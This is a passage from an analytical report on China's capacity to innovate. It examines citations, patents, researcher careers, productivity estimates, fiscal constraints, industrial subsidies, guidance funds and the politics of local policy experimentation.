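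Even China's best papers seem to be cited mostly by other Chinese papers. NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026) summarises a study of 44 million publications from 1980 to 2022, in which Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao find that between 58% and 68% of citations to Chinese papers come from other Chinese papers, even for work they class as breakthroughs. China is also becoming more isolated in co-authorship. Only 16% of its articles had a foreign co-author in 2024, according to the National Science Board, down from 22% in 2018. The American figure is 41%.

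A stricter test counts only the most-cited 1% of papers in each field. In 2022, 1.7% of American papers and 1.3% of Chinese papers were in this group. The average American paper is therefore still more likely to become very influential, although the two countries are about level in engineering and chemistry. But China's rate has risen every year since 2006. China also now publishes about two and a half times as many papers as the United States, so it almost certainly has more in the top 1%, at least before any correction for home bias.

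### Patents

Patents are closer to commercial use than papers, and China's gap between quantity and influence is wider in patents than in papers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, patent offices around the world granted about 131,000 AI patents in 2024. China had 74.2% of them and the United States 12.1%. But American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, while Chinese patents received 29.8%.

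Part of this gap is due to the patents' age. The United States had 42.8% of new AI patents in 2015, when China's share was far smaller than it is now, and older patents have had more time to collect citations. Comparing China's share of one year's patents with its share of 15 years' citations is therefore misleading.

Another comparison in the AI Index allows for age by following patents for ten years after publication. By then, 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations, compared with 19% of American ones. This gap isn't strong evidence that many Chinese patents are worthless, because South Korea's figure is 42% and few people doubt that South Korea is technologically advanced. Citation habits differ between countries, and inventors everywhere tend to cite domestic patents. American filings often cite Chinese patents, much more than Chinese filings cite American ones, which if anything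 reduces the citations that American patents receive.

The National Science Board avoids much of the age problem by comparing patents from a single year. Of the AI patents granted to American inventors in 2021, 1.73% were among the world's most-cited 1%. The Chinese figure was 1.36%, well above the European Union's 0.84%. China therefore has a very large number of AI patents and a respectable share of highly cited ones. The American advantage is larger in quantum technology (1.84% to 1.27%) and much larger in biotechnology (3.07% to 1.18%).

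Chinese patent totals are still a poor guide to inventiveness, partly because officials have rewarded companies and universities for filing. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, reports that Chinese applicants file fewer than 10% of their applications abroad. A patent protects an invention only in the places that grant it, so an inventor who expects to sell worldwide has good reason to pay for foreign protection. A company that sells only in China may not need it, however valuable its invention.

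### People

China had the equivalent of about eight million full-time R&D workers in 2025, judging by the statistics bureau's figures for total R&D spending and spending per worker. Its universities awarded 53,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, compared with 45,000 in the United States in 2023.

In 2024 students on temporary visas earned 38% of the American doctorates, and 61% of those in computer science. The National Science Board reports that about three-quarters of such graduates are still in the United States five years later and about two-thirds after ten. These stay rates are from 2023, so they describe people who finished their studies in about 2018 and 2013. They also cover all nationalities, so they cannot show what Chinese graduates are choosing now.

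The United States has since become less attractive to foreign talent. The number of foreign students taking science and engineering degrees there fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025, mainly because of a 24% fall at master's level. According to the AI Index, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year, though slightly more still arrive than leave. The database behind these figures covers only talent outside China, so it cannot show how many people chose a Chinese job instead.

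The most detailed evidence on Chinese AI researchers concerns a single company, DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of the researchers who wrote the company's first five major papers. It challenged the common beliefs that DeepSeek had relied on inexperienced graduates and that Chinese AI depends on American training. Only 24% of the researchers had any American ties, and most of those had spent just one year in the United States.

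A June 2026 Hoover Institution update by Zegart and Johnston covers seven papers with 356 authors. They established affiliations for 271 authors, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down from 55.2% a year earlier. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

The first finding is the stronger one, and shows that Chinese institutions can supply most of the researchers for a leading AI company. The 70.3% figure is much weaker evidence of a general return to China, because the sample includes only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers. A Chinese researcher who studied in California and then joined Google would not appear in it, so the share of all Chinese AI researchers who return from the United States could be far lower.

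Foreign experience may also matter more among the leading researchers. Only ten of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers have spent their whole careers in China, though some records may be incomplete. The 80 authors who have had an American affiliation are the most-cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China.

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of these researchers' ability. In 2025 the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author on a technical report about OpenAI's o1 model, according to a Stanford HAI brief on the first study. A year later DeepSeek's median was 681. Much of the increase probably came from the fame of DeepSeek's own papers, since the researchers' ability could hardly have improved that much in a year.

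It is unclear how typical DeepSeek is. MUFG's newsletter cites a broader analysis by *The Economist*, based on papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, which also found that China and the United States were ahead of other countries as places where leading researchers work. In a wider report on American talent in September 2026, Zegart and Johnston concluded that the United States' advantages over China were narrowing rapidly.

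### Does China lack original research?

China's government conceded in its 2017 AI plan that the country lacked major original results. Skeptics still say so, and they can point to the low share of research spending that goes to basic research, the heavy reliance of Chinese papers on citations from within China, and the many Chinese patents that nobody cites.

Caroline Wagner, who studies science policy, notes in Down To Earth's *China surpasses US in research spending* (2026) that by 2022 China ranked first in the world in most-cited papers. She sees a structural shift in where science happens. Nagaraj and Yao find that China now produces more than 60% of breakthrough publications in materials engineering, communications engineering and physical chemistry, while the United States still dominates biomedical research. According to the AI Index, the number of Chinese papers among each year's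 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the American number fell from 64 to 46. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both, and citations from within China may have helped some of the Chinese papers.

The general claim is therefore out of date, at least in engineering, chemistry, materials and AI. It may still be true that Chinese scientists are excellent at advancing established fields but less likely to start new ones. Citation counts cannot settle this, because a small improvement in a crowded field such as batteries can be cited more often than a strange idea that nobody else is working on yet. It often takes decades to recognise that a paper founded a new field, so Chinese scientists may already have published such papers without anyone noticing.

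Self-reliance depends more on competent engineers than on original discoveries. Leading the world in AI innovation requires more originality, although a fast follower can make a lot of progress there too.

Leadership in research doesn't match success in industry very closely either. China has done well in medicines, even though the United States leads in biomedical research, and has done badly in advanced chips, despite publishing more in that field than any other country. More papers would probably do little to help its chipmakers. Part of the problem may be the gap between laboratories and companies that Ben Murphy describes. In 2024 government institutions produced 25% of China's AI papers and companies produced 18%, while in the United States companies produced about a quarter. But in jet engines and high-end machine tools, much of what Chinese firms lack is know-how that never appears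 in papers.

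## Can China's economy bear the cost?

China has to pay for its laboratories, chip factories and subsidies out of an economy that is growing much more slowly than it used to. Growth averaged 9.5% a year from 1978 to 2007, according to Zhu's *China's Productivity Challenge* (2024). In the first nine months of 2026 it was 4.6%. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of about 3.5% by 2029–30. Beijing can still spend more on technology when the economy is growing slowly, but more of the money has to come from other uses.

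### How economists measure productivity

An economy can produce more by adding capital (machines, buildings, roads), by adding labour, or by using both better. Growth accounting is a way to separate the three. Economists measure the growth of output, capital and labour, and treat whatever the inputs do not explain as growth in total factor productivity:

*productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)*

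The shares are the parts of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. They serve as weights because, if markets work reasonably well, an input's earnings roughly reflect what it adds to output.

Suppose output grows by 5% and capital by 6%, while labour shrinks by 0.5%, and each input receives half of national income. Productivity has then grown by 5 − 3 + 0.25 = 2.25%. If officials overstated growth and output really grew by 3%, productivity grew by only 3 − 3 + 0.25 = 0.25%. Overstating GDP growth by two points would therefore account for nearly all of the measured productivity growth. In practice the error in productivity growth may be a little smaller, since officials who overstate output may overstate investment too. If capital really grew by 5%, productivity growth would be 0.75%.

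The 2026 figures show why some economists distrust China's GDP data. *中国发布丨国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026), from the state news site 中国网, reports official growth of 4.6% for the first nine months, even though fixed investment fell by 7.2% and retail sales of consumer goods rose by only 1.1%. Exports rose by 16.4%, but imports rose by 22.3%, so the goods surplus grew by only about 3% in value. The growth figure could still be right, because the investment series includes land purchases, which do not count towards GDP, and services, well over half of the economy, grew by 5.2%.

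### How far has productivity growth fallen?

Researchers mostly agree that China's productivity growth fell after about 2007, but they disagree about how much growth remains. *Recent Productivity Trends in China* (Brandt, Litwack and colleagues, 2022) uses official output figures and compares its results with the Penn World Table, an international economic database whose own estimates of Chinese growth are lower.

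| Estimate | Before the slowdown | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt and colleagues | 3.1% a year (2000–09) | 1.1% (2010–19) |
| Penn World Table, edition 10.0 | 3.1% (2000–09) | 0.7% (2010–19) |
| MERICS | More than 4% (2000–09) | 2.3% (2010–19), 1.7% (2020–23) |
| Zhu | More than 4% (1978–2007) | About 1% (to 2022) |

Some of the disagreement comes from the GDP figures. Penn World Table 10.0 puts China's growth between 1953 and 2019 an average of 2.7 percentage points a year below the official figures. Its estimate of productivity growth for 1980–2019 is 1.7%, compared with 2.7% from Brandt and colleagues, although the two series rise and fall together.

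Estimates can differ even when they draw on the same database. MERICS also cites the Penn World Table, but its figures run to 2023, so they must come from a later edition. A chart on Noahpinion, an economics blog, is based on the same database and shows productivity growth of about zero or below since 2011. The starting year may explain a little of the difference, because government stimulus produced a brief recovery in 2010, but revisions to the data probably matter more. Estimates also depend on how researchers treat education. Brandt and colleagues count better schooling as an input, while a simpler calculation would attribute the same gain to productivity.

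Zhu, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, used a standard growth model to test how much the decline mattered. If productivity had grown by 3% a year from 2007 to 2022 instead of about 1%, output growth would have been 2.67 percentage points higher. Avoiding the fall in employment and continuing to raise the investment rate would together have added less than half a point. Productivity has such a large effect because a more productive economy also generates more income to invest. When capital and labour each receive half of income, each extra point of productivity growth eventually adds about two points to output growth.

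How much of this growth China could recover depends partly on why it was lost. Brandt and colleagues point to the stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis, much of which went into infrastructure and housing. Capital per unit of output nearly doubled in infrastructure and rose by 56% in housing, but by only about a quarter in business. Zhu blames top-down industrial policy more. Noahpinion adds causes that no government could have avoided, such as the shrinking supply of easily copied foreign technology and of farm workers who could move to more productive city jobs. Productivity growth also slowed in the rest of the world.

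China's government could stop building unneeded roads, but it cannot repeat the easiest part of catch-up growth (growth from adopting methods that richer countries already use). Brandt and colleagues still see plenty of room for catch-up growth, because Chinese incomes and productivity remain far below those of rich countries.

### Money and people for technology

The property slump affects technology mainly through local budgets. Cities used to raise much of their money by selling land to developers. In 2020 the central government sharply limited developers' borrowing, and land sales collapsed. Property sales fell from about 18 trillion yuan in 2021 to 8 trillion in 2025, according to *China's Emerging Economic Engine* (Miao, 2026), an article in the IMF's magazine. Sales of new property fell by another 13.9% in the first nine months of 2026.

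Miao is fairly optimistic about the new industries, but thinks they are still too small to replace property. The car industry's revenue passed 11 trillion yuan in 2025, well above property sales. But much of that revenue goes to suppliers of steel, parts and other inputs. Car manufacturing itself contributed only 1.6% of GDP, compared with about 6% from real estate.

Debt limits local governments further. The IMF estimates that Chinese government debt was almost 127% of GDP in 2025 and will pass 135% in 2026, according to Newswav's *IMF urges China to pivot towards consumer-led expansion* (2026). Any such total depends on how much borrowing it includes by local government financing vehicles, which are companies that local authorities use to borrow outside their budgets. MERICS cites estimates that these companies owe 90 to 110 trillion yuan, on top of 48 trillion of official local debt in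 2024.

Local governments provide more than 90% of the spending on industry in China's main public budget. Some have paid public employees late, and some have raised money by imposing arbitrary fines on companies, a practice known in China as "deep-sea fishing". A local government this short of money is a poor source of research grants, and may take money from the companies that Beijing wants to innovate.

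The central government is in a better position. DiPippo and colleagues think it can still borrow on a large scale, both directly and through state banks. But interest already took up almost a fifth of central government spending in 2025. Higher prices have made old debts slightly easier to service. Output in current prices grew by about 5.6% in the first nine months of 2026, a percentage point more than real growth, based on the figures in Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026).

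Weak consumption limits what companies can earn at home. Garcia-Macia (2026), in *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth*, attributes weak consumption to the property slump and a weak social safety net, which make households reluctant to spend. Companies have turned to foreign customers instead, and net exports supplied almost a third of China's growth in 2025. New trade barriers would therefore reduce the money many companies have for research. However, demand for new technology is stronger than overall consumption. Electric vehicles made up nearly half of new car sales in 2025, and retail sales of communications equipment rose by 18.1% in the first nine months of 2026.

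Company profits matter more for research than public budgets do, because companies do most of the research. MERICS reports that industrial companies' operating profits fell from 9.2 trillion yuan in 2021 to 7.2 trillion in 2025, when almost a quarter of them lost money. But in the first eight months of 2026, industrial profits were 15.7% higher than a year earlier. If that growth rate held all year, profits would recover a little more than half of their fall since 2021. Rising prices probably explain part of the gain, so it may not last.

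Ageing has reduced total employment since 2015, but technology companies do not seem to face a general shortage of recruits. China has about eight million R&D workers, only about 1% of its workforce, and youth unemployment was 16.9% in March 2026. Unemployed graduates cannot replace experienced chip engineers, but the shortage of those engineers has little to do with population size.

Ageing is more likely to affect technology through the budget. The IMF has considered raising social spending by 1% of GDP, especially in rural areas, as one way to increase consumption. That is a modest sum for pensions and healthcare in an ageing country, but it is more than the government's entire science budget, which was 0.9% of GDP in 2025.

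### What industrial policy costs

Three IMF economists have made the most ambitious estimate of the cost. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025) puts four kinds of support for favoured sectors at about 4% of GDP a year. At the economy's present size, that is about 5.6 trillion yuan, compared with the 3.9 trillion yuan China spent on R&D in 2025.

Cash subsidies are the simplest to count, because companies listed on the stock market must disclose them. For tax relief, Garcia-Macia and colleagues compared the tax that companies paid with what they would have owed at the standard rate of 25%. A company that earns 1 billion yuan and pays 15%, the rate for approved high-tech firms, gets a tax break of 100 million yuan. For loans and land, they estimated a market price and counted the discount as a subsidy. If a company borrows 1 billion yuan at 3% when a commercial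 lender would have charged 5%, the subsidy is worth 20 million yuan a year. The land prices came from the official land registry.

The weakest step is extrapolating from listed companies, which produced only about 9% of China's output in 2023, to the rest of the economy. Garcia-Macia and colleagues assumed that other companies received support at similar rates, but DiPippo and colleagues cite evidence that they may not have. Between 2007 and 2013, listed companies received roughly 30% to 50% of all subsidies to industrial firms.

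For example, suppose listed companies account for a quarter of an industry's sales and receive 100 billion yuan in subsidies. If other companies received subsidies at the same rate relative to their sales, the industry's total would be 400 billion yuan. If the listed companies instead received 40% of all subsidies, the total would be 250 billion yuan.

An older study, CSIS's *Red Ink*, put the cost at at least 1.73% of GDP in 2019. It counted more kinds of support, but relied mostly on observable spending and put a much lower value on hidden discounts. DiPippo led that study too, so his criticism of the IMF is partly a defence of a rival estimate, though his objection about listed companies is sound. The true figure could well lie between the two. Even the lower figure is far above *Red Ink*'s estimates for South Korea (0.67%), Japan (0.50%) and the United States (0.39%). Neither study puts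 a monetary value on trade protection or official preferences for Chinese suppliers.

China's government disputes the IMF's estimates of how large and how wasteful its policies are, according to The Edge Singapore. The IMF says international comparisons are difficult, but notes that state aid in the European Union was about 1.5% of GDP in 2022.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues also estimated how much industrial policy lowers productivity by putting capital and labour in the wrong places. Suppose an extra million yuan of equipment adds 80,000 yuan a year to output in a subsidised factory and 150,000 in an unsubsidised one. Moving the equipment to the unsubsidised factory would raise output by 70,000 yuan a year. Subsidies prevent this by making it profitable for the first factory to keep expanding. Trade barriers and regulations tend instead to hold production below its most efficient level.

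Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimated that industrial policies lower China's total factor productivity by about 1.2%. Their model relates such policies to the distribution of capital and labour across a broad sample of companies.

This is a loss in the level of productivity, not in its growth rate. Each year, China produces about 1.2% less than it otherwise would with the same capital and labour, or roughly 1.7 trillion yuan at today's prices. If the policy instead cut productivity growth by 1.2 percentage points a year, the loss after ten years would be more than 11%. Adding the 1.2% to the 4% of GDP that the support costs would overstate the total loss, because most of a subsidy moves money from the state to a company.

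The 1.2% estimate makes it hard to blame the slowdown mainly on misdirected subsidies. Brandt and colleagues' figures imply that productivity in 2019 was about 18% lower than if it had kept growing at its earlier rate. Even if the entire 1.2% loss had arisen in that decade, it would explain only about one-fifteenth of the shortfall. The IMF estimate does not refute Zhu's broader case against top-down policy, which also includes the decline of local reform. The IMF also criticizes the subsidies. Its *People's Republic of China* (2026), an annual review of the economy, lists unwarranted industrial policy and debt-financed, state-led investment among the causes of weakening productivity.

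The estimate covers only misallocation. It leaves out what subsidised companies learn over time and the value of secure supplies. These benefits could be worth more than 1.2% of productivity, or very little.

### Has state support peaked?

Several kinds of state support have levelled off or fallen since about 2022. DiPippo and colleagues added up the subsidies that more than 5,000 listed non-financial companies disclosed, and applied the IMF's method to the same companies' tax breaks.

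| Support | Peak | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cash subsidies to listed companies | About 240 billion yuan (2022) | 182 billion (2025) |
| Tax breaks for listed companies | 367 billion yuan (2022) | 308 billion (2025) |
| Government procurement | 4.1% of GDP (2016) | 2.5% (2024) |

Before this fall, subsidies had risen for years from about 80 billion yuan in 2013, so over the whole period they grew about as fast as the economy. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* shows grants growing at a similar rate over the past decade and tax benefits growing faster.

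DiPippo and colleagues regard tight budgets as a significant reason for the recent decline. Government revenue has been flat since 2020, before adjusting for inflation, and the combined budget deficit reached 9% of GDP in 2025. But part of the decline was probably deliberate. Beijing wants to reduce involution, the Chinese term for ruinous competition in which firms cut prices and add capacity without profit. In March 2026 it announced a national list of subsidies that local governments may not offer. The drop in tax breaks also partly reflects lower profits, since a company that earns less saves less from a reduced tax rate.

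The cuts did reach the industries that Beijing favours. In 2024 subsidies fell most for industrial and information-technology companies, which had also received the largest increases since 2018. Meanwhile, the government made tax relief for research more generous. Since 2023, eligible companies have been able to deduct 200 yuan from their taxable profit for every 100 yuan they spend on R&D. DiPippo and colleagues put the resulting subsidy at more than 32% of R&D spending, compared with 15% in the average OECD country and 3% in the United States. This relief costs the treasury money only when companies report R&D spending. A 2021 study by König and colleagues, cited by Noahpinion, found that some Chinese companies relabel ordinary investment as R&D to get the tax break.

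Beijing also gets companies to pay for policies that it would once have funded itself. State-owned enterprises bought about 38 trillion yuan of goods and services in 2022, more than ten times as much as government bodies did. When the government tells a state power company to try a new Chinese turbine, the company bears much of the cost and risk, and little of this appears in the budget. Support has therefore fallen less than visible subsidies have. Some of the cost will appear later, as lower profits at state companies or bad loans at state banks.

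### Can Beijing fund technology while households struggle?

Perhaps none of this matters much for the technologies Beijing cares about most, because China's economy is so large that even expensive programmes take only a small part of it. The national chip fund, the best known of China's guidance funds (state-backed funds meant to draw private money into favoured industries), raised 344 billion yuan for its third round in 2024. That is about 0.25% of one year's GDP, and it will be invested over several years. All three rounds together come to less than 0.5%.

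The new five-year plan's target for R&D looks affordable as well. If research spending grew by 7% a year and the economy by 4%, R&D would rise from 2.8% of GDP to about 3.2% after five years. Companies would pay for most of the increase. IMF staff think that China could cut industrial support by about 2% of GDP and become more productive as a result. A fraction of those savings would pay for another chip fund every year.

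Weak consumption can even help finance industry. Households mostly save what they do not spend, and state banks can lend those savings to manufacturers at low rates. In the first nine months of 2026, high-tech manufacturing output grew by 14.3%, while retail sales of consumer goods barely rose. Official figures show real income per person growing by 4.4%, so the weakness is mostly in household spending, not income.

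This argument is strong for a short list of programmes that the central government pays for itself, but weaker for China's technology policy as a whole, because the government has never kept to a short list. According to Rhodium Group, more than 98% of companies on China's main stock exchanges received subsidies in 2020, partly because officials also use subsidies to protect jobs and social stability. DiPippo and colleagues find that some of the largest subsidies relative to profits go to retail and farming. Cutting subsidies to such companies could pay for a great deal of chip research, but officials would have to accept the resulting closures and unemployment.

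Public money also covers only part of the cost. The central government can keep a chipmaker in business, but it cannot easily replace the research budgets of thousands of private companies if their profits fall, or make up for lost demand at home. On present evidence, a shortage of money does not seem to be the main constraint on China's top priorities, but it probably is for many indebted cities and the less favoured companies that depend on them.

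This arrangement would appear to be breaking down if company R&D grew more slowly than the economy for several years, the science budget fell as a share of GDP, or a chip fund could not raise its next round. A sharp rise in the central government's borrowing costs would be a more serious sign, because so much of the system now depends on its credit. Slow growth, falling house prices or a lower subsidy total would not be enough to show this, since Beijing could still protect its priorities even if all three occurred.

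R&D spending is still growing faster than the economy, and the science budget has held steady. Investment is more worrying, because in the first nine months of 2026 manufacturing investment fell by 2.1% and private investment outside property fell by 6.7%. If the cuts are mostly in solar panels and cars, they may only mean that the campaign against excess capacity is working. Similar cuts in chipmaking equipment, where the country still has too little capacity, would be much stronger evidence that China was running short of money.

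## Do China's political institutions help or hinder innovation?

China's central government chooses its priority technologies but leaves most of the work to ministries, more than 3,200 provincial, city and county governments, state banks, investment funds and thousands of companies. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist, calls this "directed improvisation" in Project Syndicate's *China's Economic Paradox*. Leaders in Beijing signal what they want, and officials respond according to their own political incentives, so much depends on what the Party rewards.

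### How a priority reaches a company

The Party leadership sets priorities. In 2018 it turned several leading groups (committees of senior officials), including those for reform and for economic policy, into permanent Party commissions with their own offices. In 2023 it added commissions for finance and for science and technology. These bodies steer the ministries, which write the detailed plans. The industry ministry handles manufacturing and applied technology, while the science ministry concentrates on basic research. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*, a chapter from the USCC, the congressional commission that employs Blaugher and Gordon, reports that central agencies issued 445 policy documents to carry out Made in China 2025.

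Local governments do most of the work that the central government does not do itself. Under most central directives, they can decide whether and when to take part, and local industry departments answer mainly to their own provincial or city government. But the Party controls appointments and promotions at every level, so ambitious officials have good reason to pay attention to what Beijing wants.

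If the central government wants China to make more of its own high-precision robot parts, the industry ministry can publish a list of technical problems and fund teams that promise to solve them by a set date. Provinces and cities add robots to their own plans. A city may offer a parts maker cheap land or a tax break, and its guidance fund may buy shares in the company. The central bank can lend cheaply to commercial banks that finance the kinds of investment the government favours. In 2024 it set up a 500-billion-yuan programme to do this for innovation and new equipment.

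The company may also win an official title. Since 2018 the industry ministry has named about 14,600 "Little Giants", smaller companies with specialised technology that could replace foreign suppliers. Nearly 90% are manufacturers. The title brings easier credit, tax relief and priority in public purchasing, and reassures banks that the state supports the company. Companies that miss their performance targets can lose these benefits. But the ministry seems to apply its entry criteria loosely, and the USCC notes that many companies receive support without specialising in advanced technology. A separate title, "Single Champion", goes to manufacturers that have spent at least ten years on one product and rank in the world's top three for it.

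The Party also has a presence inside companies. Half of private firms had a Party unit by 2018, according to a survey that DiPippo and colleagues cite, though this does not show how much influence the units have. State bodies have bought "golden shares" in some large internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. These stakes are only 1% or 2% but carry special rights such as a board seat or a veto.

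This gives companies a reason to present themselves as strategic. A manufacturer that describes its product as a way to reduce China's dependence on other countries may find it easier to borrow than a competitor that has a better product but describes it less persuasively.

### Patent targets

Officials can most easily satisfy their superiors with results that are simple to count. In 2006 the central government began a campaign for home-grown innovation and gave officials targets for patents. Ang, Jia and colleagues (2023) studied the effects in *China's Low-Productivity Innovation Drive*, using 4.6 million patents filed in China between 1990 and 2014 and measuring each patent's novelty as a proxy for its quality. They found that the targets, combined with political competition among officials, led local governments to put relatively more effort into patents with little novelty, some of them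 possibly junk. The number of patents surged, while the share of novel patents fell.

A mayor who needs results within a few years can subsidise patent applications or press universities and companies to file more of them, but cannot order a discovery. According to ITIF (2021), subsidies at every level of government helped raise Chinese patent applications from 25,000 in 2000 to 1.4 million in 2018. Another study, by Nan Jia, Kenneth Huang and Cyndi Zhang, found that innovation policy sharply increased the number of patents at certain state-owned firms but made them less novel (PR Newswire, 2020). Jia and Huang also worked on the study of patent targets, so the two results are not entirely independent.

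The number of novel patents can rise even as their share of all patents falls. If a country goes from 30 novel patents out of 100 to 60 out of 400, the novel share halves but the number doubles. Ang and colleagues criticise the campaign's waste when they call it "enormous in scale but low in productivity", but this does not imply that it produced nothing. Their data end in 2014, before Made in China 2025 began. By 2021, a respectable share of China's AI patents were highly cited.

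### Guidance funds and the chip scandal

Guidance funds were supposed to bring commercial judgment to industrial policy. A government provides the initial money and sets the priorities, while professional managers choose the investments, often alongside private investors. The number of funds rose from fewer than 100 in 2014 to more than 2,100 in 2024. By 2025 they had commitments of more than 13 trillion yuan but had invested only about half of that.

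Local governments usually require their funds to invest locally, so a fund in a poor province with no good chip company must invest in a bad one or in none. DiPippo and colleagues report that this has led cities to finance the same kinds of chip and electric-vehicle projects.

Many funds also avoid the risks they were set up to take. More than half of local funds have used contracts that force a start-up to buy back the fund's shares if the company misses a target for revenue or for listing on the stock market. The company then has to find the money just when it is struggling, so the investment is in effect a loan. Funds typically last six or seven years, but many companies developing difficult technologies need 12 to 15. Officials whose superiors judge them on short-term results also have little reason to accept a loss now for a success that may come under their successors.

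The headline totals for guidance funds are also misleading. DiPippo and colleagues cite a study of 1,849 funds, which found that only 26% had raised their target amount by 2021 and only about a third had made any investments. Other research finds that guidance funds improve start-ups' access to capital and increase their patenting. The better access to capital is encouraging, but the increase in patenting is weaker evidence of innovation because Chinese officials have rewarded people for filing patents.

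Corruption investigations in 2022 into the national chip fund, the best-known guidance fund, led to accusations that senior managers had steered billions to favoured companies and embezzled state money. Such a fund is vulnerable to corruption because a few people control a great deal of money, political pressure to spend it is strong, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether a chip project is sound. Hongxin Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Wuhan, collapsed after political pressure and weak oversight had helped unqualified firms obtain large state investments.

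The scandal does not prove that the chip fund invested badly. The fund reported a 125% return between 2014 and 2019 on its first round of investments in listed companies. But share prices can rise without chips getting better, especially when investors know that the state is supporting the company.

Beijing has responded with more rules. Guidelines from January 2025 tell governments not to judge a fund by one failed project or one bad year, and can protect managers from liability for losses if they did due diligence. Further rules in January 2026 introduced lists of permitted and forbidden investments, compulsory registration and annual evaluations. The later rules conflict with the earlier ones, because managers who have to justify every investment to several ministries may become more honest but are unlikely to take more risks.

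### Duplication and involution

A local official who attracts a car factory gains jobs and tax revenue for the city and an achievement to show superiors. If the factory adds to a national glut, other cities bear most of the cost. Hundreds of officials therefore have good reason to attract car factories even when the country already has too many.

Ang reports that China has more than 450 car factories and that a third of them use less than 20% of their capacity. Local governments keep weak companies in business. According to MERICS, the share of industrial companies that lose money almost doubled in the decade to 2025. A 2022 study by David Bulman, Xun Yan and Qiong Zhang, cited by DiPippo and colleagues, found that officials' concern for promotion and stability led them to direct subsidies and tax breaks to large, unproductive, loss-making firms. This reduced the entry of new firms and slowed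 productivity growth. Protecting failing companies does more damage than funding too many new ones, because it stops competition from driving weak companies out of the market.

Beijing calls the result involution. Its main remedy is the "unified national market", a programme it introduced in 2022 and made a core objective of the current five-year plan. The aim is to apply the same market rules across the country, stop local governments from favouring local companies in their purchasing, and limit the subsidies they use to attract investment. If a carmaker in one province could sell freely to every city government, fewer provinces would need their own carmaker.

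Enforcement is the weak point. Local officials still do much of the review meant to stop unfair local policies, so they may end up policing their own governments. Bankruptcy is often slow and open to local interference. MERICS also doubts that the programme will work.

Some of the duplication starts with the central government, which has told the country to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. In July 2025 Xi complained that provinces kept proposing projects in these industries, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?"

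### The crackdown on internet companies

The state can also damage companies that need no help from it. In 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's regulators. The authorities then stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, and made it restructure under closer financial supervision. In 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan over exclusive dealing and the delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan over coercive contracts. It also blocked a merger between two game-streaming companies. In 2022 regulators fined DiDi, a ride-hailing company that had listed in New York the year before, 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws.

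Some of these cases concerned real abuses of market power that regulators elsewhere might also have punished. The harm to innovation comes from uncertainty. An entrepreneur can plan around a strict competition law, but cannot easily plan for a company losing its stock market listing because of a speech. Investors may then prefer businesses that the government already favors, even if they are not the most promising.

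It is hard to measure how much innovation the crackdown prevented. MERICS cites figures showing that new start-ups fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, and links the decline to regulation and to young people's reluctance to accept long hours and uncertain rewards. Even if the count were complete, the 98% fall would be a poor estimate of the crackdown's effect, because the pandemic and the property slump came in the same years.

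 The figures therefore support a sharp decline in start-ups much better than they support any single explanation for it.

Beijing has since tried to reassure private companies. It published a list of promises in 2023 and passed a law in 2025 that commits the state to fair competition and equal market access. Paying the state's overdue debts might help more. Government bodies, public institutions and state-owned entities had an estimated 4.5 trillion yuan of these debts in 2025.

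### Experiment and competition

The race to build electric cars wasted a lot of money, but it also produced BYD, NIO and XPeng. In the early 2010s dozens of cities tried to become centres of the industry, each with its own mix of subsidies, cheap land, public contracts and industrial parks. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Princeton, told the USCC that China often tries several strategies at once and then quickly gives more support to those that seem to be working. The government can let many companies enter and withdraw support from those that fall behind, so it does not need to know in advance which is best. At least seven Chinese companies are now trying to develop reusable rockets.

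Local governments have experimented with far more than cars. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, used 3.7 million official documents to trace the origins of 115,679 policies between 2004 and 2020. Of the policies that city governments had in force, 82% began locally, and about three-quarters of those spread from place to place without explicit action by Beijing. Before 2013, officials who introduced new policies were more likely to be promoted. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* finds that the first counties to adopt bottom-up reforms were typically politically peripheral, where officials had more room to take risks.

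Competition for promotion can also stop good ideas from spreading. Luo and colleagues find that local leaders tend to avoid copying their closest rivals, since a successful copy would add to the rival's reputation. The effect is small, but it is largest between cities with similar economies, which have the most to learn from each other.

### Long horizons

The central government can support a technology for much longer than most local funds do. Its science plan for 2006 to 2020 included 16 large national projects, among them the C919 airliner and BeiDou, a satellite navigation system that now covers the world. When progress disappointed China's leaders around 2012, they kept the goals but shifted towards helping companies lead innovation. In 2015 they added another 16 projects, including quantum communications and AI.

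A long-term plan can sustain a project until it works, but it can also keep money flowing to a failure. Long-term plans also do not guarantee continuity. Luo and colleagues find that the number of places adopting a policy falls by 23% after the minister who began it leaves office. Officials seem to lose interest in a policy when its sponsor can no longer reward them for it.

### Flywheels

The USCC sees the connections between China's industries as the country's main advantage. Its chapter uses "industrial commons" to mean the suppliers, skilled workers, machinery and practical knowledge that many manufacturers can draw on. Progress in one industry improves this shared base and makes progress easier in the next, a process the commission compares to interlocking flywheels.

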